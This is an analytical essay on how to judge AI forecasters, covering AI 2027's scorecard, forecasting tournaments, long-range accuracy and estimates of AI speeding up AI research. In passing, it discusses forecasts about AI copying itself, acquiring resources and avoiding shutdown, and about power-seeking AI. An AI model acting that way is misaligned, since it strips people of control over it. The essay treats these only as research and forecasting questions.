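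In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Kokotajlo to review his own story. Kokotajlo had foreseen the order in which chatbots, written reasoning and agents would appear, and thought he had been lucky to get the years so nearly right. He had wrongly expected companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, when they actually used maths, coding and web research. He had also underestimated how many people would use chatbots, predicting hundreds of millions of users in 2026.

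Kokotajlo's forecast of AI propaganda shows how much a grade can depend on who assigns it. Alexander had counted it as an error. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had probably been wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. A reader of the interview judged the forecast correct, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems influence people in less visible ways. But the story had described rival political groups retreating into separate parts of the internet. If hidden influence also counts as a success, it is hard to imagine what outcome would have shown the forecast to be wrong.

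Readers know about this story largely because it came true, so selection is also a concern here. But selection explains a success most easily when many people have tried, and Kokotajlo pointed out that hardly anyone writes forecasts as complete stories. Random guessing also could not produce 19 correct predictions out of 35 when many were this specific. Luck probably explains some of the exact dates, but not the whole sequence of technologies. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had "no illusions" about being as lucky again.

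Collier found the story's accuracy alarming and asked how much it should increase trust in AI 2027. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He noted that AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead but covers more technological change, including an intelligence explosion. The share of the story's predictions graded correct fell with each chapter, which supports some caution. But the later chapters also made more predictions, so part of the fall may come from their greater detail.

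### One set of grades, several scores

An independent tracker of AI 2027 divided the scenario into 53 predictions and followed them for about a year. By spring 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its author reported that 27 of the 53 were confirmed, ahead or on track. Counting only confirmed predictions lowers the score to 14 of 53, while leaving out those not yet testable raises it to 27 of 44.

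| What counts as a success | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 that are neither untestable nor "emerging" | 87% |

None of these scores is dishonest, but counting an on-track prediction as a success is itself a forecast, because the prediction hasn't come true yet. The total also didn't show a pattern that the author thought more important. Most predictions about AI's abilities were behind schedule, while some about security had come true early. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's Agent-2 was due to show similar skill.

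Graders have just as much freedom in scoring partial successes. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) graded the ten forecasts that this annual review of the field made in 2025 as 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing, 45% if they count for half and 70% if they count in full. The choice mattered less for the review's 59 earlier predictions, where the rate was 53% or 59%.

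Whether 53% is a good score depends on how likely the predictions seemed beforehand. The State of AI Report argues that comparing this score with a coin toss is unfair, because most of its predictions were of unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score higher but tell readers nothing. If informed outsiders had given these events a 25% chance on average, 53% would be excellent, whereas if they had given them 50%, it would be ordinary. Nobody can judge the score without those probabilities.

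### Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

Two reviews of recent AI forecasts reached nearly opposite conclusions. Taylor found that public predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, looked at the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated it.

Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, including one that an AI agent called Manus would improve enough in six months to replace half of all white-collar jobs. Another was that AI would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, where the best result was 37.2%. The only underestimate was Taylor's own prediction about a word puzzle. The other two were a correct forecast by Gary Marcus and a partly correct one about training methods.

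Todd (2026) compared groups of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April.

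Todd also underestimated the pace of progress, although he was more optimistic than most. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each reviewer found forecasts. Taylor used a convenience sample of predictions that people had chosen to make in public, and people seldom post that they expect nothing remarkable. Many of Todd's figures come from panels whose members all answered the same questions, including people who would never have volunteered an opinion. The panels are therefore a better guide to what forecasters in general believed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) took Taylor's kind of selection further by grading only "the loudest public predictions". Of the five predictions it had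 settled by August, one had come true.

The reviews also covered different times and topics. Taylor's grades stop at the end of 2025, while Todd's include the faster progress of 2026. The AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts had also been fairly accurate or slightly high through the end of 2025. Todd relied heavily on benchmarks and revenue, while several of Taylor's predictions were about AGI or jobs. Todd agreed that most forecasters had been right to expect little effect on jobs and economic growth so far. His results are good evidence that people underestimated AI's measured abilities and sales, but not its effect on work outside the AI industry.

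Todd and Taylor also treat lateness differently. Todd wrote that readers would have done well to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18. Taylor grades a prediction as false even if it comes true a year late. McLau's forecast that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 was therefore graded false, although OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof only about nine months after the deadline. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054, so McLau's forecast was far closer than the typical researcher's.

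How close a forecast came is the fairer measure of who understood the trend, but whether it met its deadline matters more to someone who has to plan around a date. Todd's allowance is still generous, because 18 months is three times as long as six. The same factor would stretch a forecast of superintelligence in two years to anywhere from two to six years, a range that covers much of the disagreement between AI company leaders and more cautious forecasters.

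Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is one of the few people Todd credits with foreseeing the progress in mathematics. Schmidt said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians were likely within a year, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit because his forecast was public, dated and contested. But Todd chose it after the proofs appeared, from everything prominent people had said about AI. Judging whether to trust Schmidt about superintelligence requires looking at his other forecasts too.

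## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions

Even a complete and fairly graded record covers only resolved questions, and for AI most of those reach no more than a year or two ahead. Anyone who trusts a forecaster about 2040 or 2100 because of such a record assumes that short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. Forecasting skill may not even carry over between subjects. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that people who forecast superbly in one field don't necessarily do so in another, and that specialists are often poor forecasters of their own subject.

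The obvious test is to collect short-range and long-range forecasts from the same people, score the short-range ones, and wait to score the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute began such a test in 2022. It has scored the shortest-range forecasts, but it can't score the longest-range ones until 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty were superforecasters and 89 were experts in related fields. Some of the 172 questions were about the next two years and some were about 2100. Participants explained their reasoning and tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds, even though the institute offered money for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

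The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically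 significant.

Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
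| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups expected too much progress in green technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. In all six of these comparisons, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology, which may partly explain why the overall scores were so close.

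Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One rule always predicts no change, and the other continues the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, so there was little room for insight to improve the forecasts. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

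A good score on these 38 questions therefore partly reflects a forecaster's expectation that little will happen. That expectation is sensible for most questions about the next three years, but the two sides disagree about whether it is sensible for AI.

### What accurate forecasters believed about 2100

The institute compared participants' short-range scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. Epoch AI likewise found almost no link between accuracy and AI timelines in the AI Digest survey.

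Skill and risk estimates can be related even when the measured correlation is near zero. If the calculation included all 169 people, chance alone could still easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions also depend a lot on luck. If skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15, because the noise multiplies it by the square root of a quarter, which is a half.

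The scores reflect large differences in skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. But almost everyone in the tournament was a selected forecaster or a specialist, so the test mostly compared good forecasters with each other.

The risk estimates may be noisy too. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee, commenting on the announcement, thought the wording had probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that these reasons don't show how much less, and that even a much smaller effect could change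 the risk estimates a great deal.

Skill might also narrow the spread of forecasts without changing their average, which a correlation would miss. For example, half of the inaccurate forecasters might give a 1% risk and half 9%, while all the accurate ones give 5%. Both groups average 5%, so the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk is zero. But if the true risk was 5%, skill would have carried over perfectly.

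The larger limitation is that the tournament has no outcomes for 2100, so it can test whether accurate forecasters agree about the risks but not whether they are right. Even if all the top scorers had given a 1% chance of extinction, a reader would still have needed some reason to think that skill at forecasting hydrogen prices applies to extinction. The null result doesn't show that such skill is useless at long range. But because the accurate forecasters disagree, a reader can't settle on a figure for AI risk by deferring to them.

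Researchers had anticipated this problem. In 2020, a panel of experts ranked checking partly unresolved forecasts among the top priorities for AI forecasting research (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were a poor fit for existential risks, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-range stand-ins for the outcomes are hard to find. Karger and Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the first superforecasters, both later worked on the tournament. The institute has separately looked for near-term questions whose answers would change the minds of people who disagree about AI risk.

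### Whether the AI questions should count for more

A reader might ignore the hydrogen result and look only at the four AI results. The experts gave each of these outcomes two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would move a reader from even odds to over 98% confidence in the experts.

But all four results depended heavily on how fast language models improved. Suppose the experts gave a 25% chance to progress this fast, the superforecasters gave it 10%, and the two groups agreed about what would follow from it. Together, the four results could then favour the experts by at most 2.5 to 1, which would raise the reader's confidence in the experts to 71%. The right ratio is probably much closer to 2.5 than to 65. The experts also thought each of the four outcomes was less likely than not, so they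 deserve credit only relative to the superforecasters.

The experts earned this credit for expecting faster progress, and they also gave higher estimates of AI risk. How much the credit should increase trust in their risk estimates depends on why the two groups disagreed about risk. In an invented example, a superforecaster gives a 60% chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2100 and a 2% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1.2%. An expert gives 90% and 10%, for a total of 9%. If the benchmark results persuade the superforecaster to accept the expert's 90%, the total rises only to 1.8%. Most of the gap comes from what each expects powerful AI to do, and reading comprehension scores provide very little evidence about that. Faster progress could also make a catastrophe more likely by leaving less time for safety work, but the tournament's results don't measure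 this effect.

The institute's original report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most worried about AI and those least worried. If their near-term forecasts were that similar, the outcomes can't do much to show which group is right about extinction.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and effective altruists tend to take AI risk seriously. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter guessed that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas. If so, their high estimates partly reflect who took part, and AI researchers in general might have answered differently.

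Before the scores came in, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) had drawn the opposite conclusion, preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of catastrophic risk for three reasons. Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower risk estimates, people with high estimates showed signs of a bias towards pessimism, and the scant evidence on long-run forecasts was consistent with trusting generalists over specialists. The last reason now looks weaker for AI, where the specialists did better. The first was never strong, because predicting other participants' answers is a different skill from predicting events.

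Some excellent forecasters worry more about AI than the average superforecaster does. A commenter on the announcement named the forecasting group Samotsvety, the Metaculus community and Peter Wildeford, all of whom had done well in a yearly contest run by Scott Alexander. The commenter, who shared their concern, admitted that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias might explain why these names stood out.

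On balance, the AI questions should make a reader trust the experts somewhat more than the superforecasters about how quickly AI will improve, perhaps by a factor of two. They should shift trust in the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe much less. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of 9 if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91) if he hasn't.

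### How accuracy changes with distance

Old forecasts might show how quickly accuracy declines as the time range grows, but few can be scored. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found he could learn little from it. Some forecasts were too vague, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Most came without probabilities, and usually there was no simple baseline to compare them with, so he couldn't tell how hard they had been.

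Grading was another problem. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for a new study of several hundred old forecasts. One forecast, from 1975, described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The stations got those antennas in 1972, and the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years because they treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen.

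Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but it covers shorter periods. Most forecasts in his Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at giving the right answer a probability above 50%. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did four months before the close. This is compatible with their skill fading slowly, but it is weak evidence of how well they could forecast events in 2040.

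The popular claim that experts' accuracy declines towards chance five years out comes from an earlier project, which Tetlock described in a 2005 book. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected. The experts' probabilities differed from what happened by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts of one or two years, and by about 16 points for longer forecasts, mostly of three to five years. Their ability to tell which events would happen declined more than their ability to judge how much they knew, with their forecasts explaining about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and about 13% at the longer.

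Data from public forecasting sites can make distant events look easier to predict than near ones. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. On PredictionBook, where people recorded predictions about anything they liked, forecasts due within a year averaged 0.162, while those due in five years or more averaged 0.140.

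The difference arose because people chose different questions. They made more extreme forecasts about distant events, mostly saying that something wouldn't happen, and extreme forecasts earn better scores when they are right. A perfectly calibrated person giving the same probabilities would have scored 0.138 on the nearer questions and 0.118 on the distant ones, so the users fell short by almost the same amount on both. On Metaculus, though, the community's forecasts got slightly worse with distance, scoring 0.151 within a year of the answer and about 0.17 further out.

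On both sites, things happened less often than people predicted, and the error was larger for longer-range forecasts. For experienced PredictionBook users, the best simple correction lowered a 70% forecast to 64% if it was due within a year and to 49% if it was due in five years or more. The correction worked only roughly, and just 1,369 of the site's 47,548 forecasts were due that far ahead. Still, the pattern is a reason to discount confident claims that dramatic change will happen by a distant date, including claims about superintelligence.

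### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about long periods in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored forecasts that specialists and highly educated generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being accurate.

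Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons more accurately than generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists' Brier score rose from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years, still far below the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. They also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

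Expertise made no difference on questions about border changes, where specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast as they had for nuclear weapons when forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues think a plausible reason is that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science offers fewer lasting principles about when borders move.

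If that is right, how long a record stays useful depends on the subject. For AI, skill at forecasting computing power might hold up over longer periods than skill at forecasting government reactions. This would fit Kokotajlo's record, which was better on technology than on its social effects. But the comparison with nuclear programmes is loose, because they rely on known physics, while a forecast of superintelligence has to allow for discoveries nobody has made.

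The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers in that time, so a sceptic can reasonably say that the specialists were right about an easy subject in a quiet period. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they asked easy questions, but the specialists kept their advantage when the comparison included only the harder cases.

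The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened by 2022, so the specialists have the better record on this question too. But their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same as the generalists', so their record gives no reason to prefer a higher or lower figure. The similar result in the 2022 tournament might have come from comparing groups with nearly equal skill, but here the specialists had been clearly more accurate for 25 years.

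A single nuclear war would have changed the ranking of specialists and generalists. On average, the specialists gave a 5% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and the generalists gave 13%. Ten years without an attack favours the specialists by a factor of 0.95/0.87, or about 1.09. An attack would have favoured the generalists by a factor of 13/5, or 2.6. Tetlock and colleagues describe top forecasters as one badly timed nuclear war away from losing their position.

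### Skills that may transfer and habits that may not

Calibration probably carries over best. Someone who learns that only 60% of their 80% forecasts come true can be more careful on any subject and over any time span. In Tetlock's older data, calibration hardly changed with how far ahead people were forecasting. In the 25-year study, specialists and generalists were about equally well calibrated, even where the specialists were better at telling which countries would change. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that open-mindedness, training in probability, working in teams, and spending time on forecasts and revising them were associated with accuracy in that project. All of these could also help with a question about 2040.

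A person can be well calibrated on hundreds of short-range questions and still have no idea whether the risk of extinction from AI is 1% or 20%. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, and extinction is a single event. A careful forecaster who lacks knowledge would normally use how often similar things have happened, but nobody has built a superintelligence before, so there is no such record to use.

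Another skill that should transfer is adding up risk over time. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year, if the years are independent, adds up to a 63% chance over a century, but someone who averages the years will say 1%. In the 25-year study, a country with a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in five years should have had a 41% chance over 25 years if the risk stayed constant. Most forecasters raised their figures by less than this rule required, and the nuclear specialists came closest. A forecaster can therefore be accurate over five years and still give too low a figure for 25.

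However, the rule assumes constant risk. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that forecasters who think this way are more likely to be wrong when the rate of change jumps, and that top forecasters may be so well adapted to ordinary outcomes that extreme ones surprise them. Most long-range claims about AI involve a change in the rate of progress. In AI 2027, for example, the chance of superintelligence in a given year is tiny until AI can do AI research, and then very large.

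Expecting little change is the forecasting habit most likely to mislead on long-range AI questions. Forecasters who expect little change score well on elections, borders and most other subjects they practise on, and predicting no change was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. But some participants in that tournament argued for low forecasts of spending on the largest AI training runs because the cost had been stable at around $10 million for several years. In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo had correctly predicted runs costing $100 million.

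A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases, depends on which cases a forecaster counts. Hardly any technology has transformed the world economy within ten years, so a forecaster who counts past technologies will expect little change by 2030. Another might look at AI benchmark scores, which have risen quickly for years, and expect a lot. Both are using the past carefully. Choosing between their histories requires an argument about how AI works, and skill at forecasting elections is little help with that.

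*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* goes further, arguing that long-range forecasts are more like opinion polls than predictions because each depends on a rapidly growing number of conditions. The nuclear weapons results suggest that this is too sweeping for 25-year forecasts on some subjects. It is closer to the truth for forecasts of AI risk in 2100, because even good forecasters differ widely and no past result shows who is right.

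Todd's review found that superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Readers can adjust for this in forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue, because repeated underestimates show roughly how much to add. No resolved question shows how much to adjust superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk, or even whether to adjust them upward.

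## Near-term results that bear on the long-range dispute

A near-term result can help settle a long-range dispute if the long-range claim depends on it and the two sides expected different results. Many well-known results meet only one of these conditions. People disagreed about how fast driverless taxis would spread, but AI 2027's route to superintelligence doesn't depend on taxis. That route does depend on AI getting better at coding, but both sides expected that.

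### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to look for results that would meet both conditions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were specialists very concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had recommended them. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

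The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

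Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, or nearly eight bits.

Rosenberg and colleagues judged possible questions by two measures. One, the "value of information", is how far a person's belief should move, on average, when they learn the answer. It ignores the direction of the move, since a sensible forecaster expects rises and falls to cancel out. In one of their examples, a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and the chance of a yes at 20%. A yes would lower this person's estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The expected estimate is still 25%, but the average move is about 7.5 percentage points. A sceptic who starts at 1% and also gives a yes a 20% chance might go to 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no, an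 average move of just under one point.

For at least half of each group, at least one question was 5–10% as informative as being told whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

The "value of discrimination" of a question is how much its answer should change the gap between two people's beliefs. The gap can shrink on average only if they give the possible answers different odds. Each person's current belief is already the average of what they would believe after each answer, weighted by the odds they give it. If both use the same odds, the average gap stays the same as today's, so an answer that brings them closer has to be balanced by one that pushes them apart. A question can therefore matter a great deal to both people without being expected to reduce their disagreement.

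One of the best questions on this second measure was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned participants would be reassured if AI kept improving for years without showing these abilities.

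Several such questions together might close more of the gap, but nobody knows how much more, because the participants never estimated how much the answers depend on each other.

Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, the results that forecasters score most often, were not strong cruxes for either group. The strongest cruxes for the concerned participants were about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, probably because they would take such a change as a sign that something surprising had happened.

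Capabilities mattered little to the dispute because the two groups nearly agreed about them. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how long it would take to get far beyond human ability, whether AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date given for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

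The project involved only 22 people, whom the Forecasting Research Institute chose because they disagreed strongly. Better questions may exist, and the institute invited readers to suggest some. But there is reason to expect that none would be decisive, because if people knew of a near-term question that would settle the matter, and roughly what the answer would be, they would already disagree less.

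### Whether automating AI research speeds up AI

AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about whether automating AI research makes AI as a whole improve much faster, and events may settle this question sooner than the rest of the long-range dispute. AI 2027's takeoff in 2027 depends on that speedup.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that they now saw many more unsolved research problems than before. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we’re wrong if RSI is achieved". They thought that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong about all of it, because the parts of their view depend on each other.

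Unlike Scott Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider self-improvement the crux of the dispute. They expect outside obstacles to stop a self-improving AI from becoming superintelligent. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they argue that whether a system counts as strong AGI depends on its environment as well as its design, so nobody can build one entirely in a lab. It would have to learn from the real world, at the pace the real world allows. Institutions can also hold back technology for decades at great cost. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century equipment.

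Both camps also endorsed a more testable claim in that essay. They agreed that automating part of AI research before strong AGI would speed up total progress, "but not dramatically so", because some other part of the process would hold it back. A dramatic speed-up while people still run the research would surprise both camps.

### Early measurements of uplift

The first good evidence on AI R&D uplift favoured the critics of AI 2027. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. METR (2025) also gave an AI agent a few of the trial's tasks, and found that its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review. A tool can seem fast and still slow programmers down if they have to repair code like that.

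METR (2026) tried to update the trial but considered the new data unreliable. Many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the experiment will underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It still thought, from talking to participants, that AI was now probably speeding developers up more than before.

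Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and its speed by 3. Respondents put the increase in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt figures this large. It was more critical of a survey of Anthropic's staff, which it concluded provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people had answered similar surveys inaccurately before (METR, 2026).

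Uplift was also AI 2027's lowest score. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February 2026, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace overall but only 17% for uplift. A critic could fairly object that the overall figure came mostly from benchmarks, computing power and company finances, while the measure closest to an intelligence explosion was the furthest behind. Uplift distinguishes the two camps' views better than datacentre construction does, so it deserves more weight.

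However, the 17% measures how fast uplift had grown, not how large it was, and it was so low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate for early 2025. Lifland also pointed out that nobody can observe uplift directly, so this grade was a comparison of two educated guesses.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Much stronger evidence came in November 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

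METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

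Faster progress is evidence for AI 2027's mechanism only if AI is causing the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025.

From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was running at 1.7 times its normal speed. A rough check gives a similar number, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. Lifland and colleagues judged that 1.7x was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. At 1.2x, progress would probably be behind the scenario, which had AI software progress at 1.5 times its normal speed by early 2026.

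To double overall progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) worked out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the full version.

An AI model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better software has to supply all the extra growth. If software used to supply half the growth, it must now improve three times as fast for the total growth rate to double. If it used to supply two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra also arrives at a range of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

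Software progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on research labour. Cotra's simple model gives the two equal weight, so progress rises with the square root of labour, and doubling progress takes four times the labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's best guess is that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a multiple of twelve.

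Run in reverse, the model converts earlier estimates of labour into estimates of overall progress. This calculation ignores that new ideas get harder to find.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of software progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, May 2026 | 1.4x to 2x | 1.2x to 1.4x | 1.1x to 1.3x |
| Greenblatt, by August 2026 | 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.15x to 1.2x |
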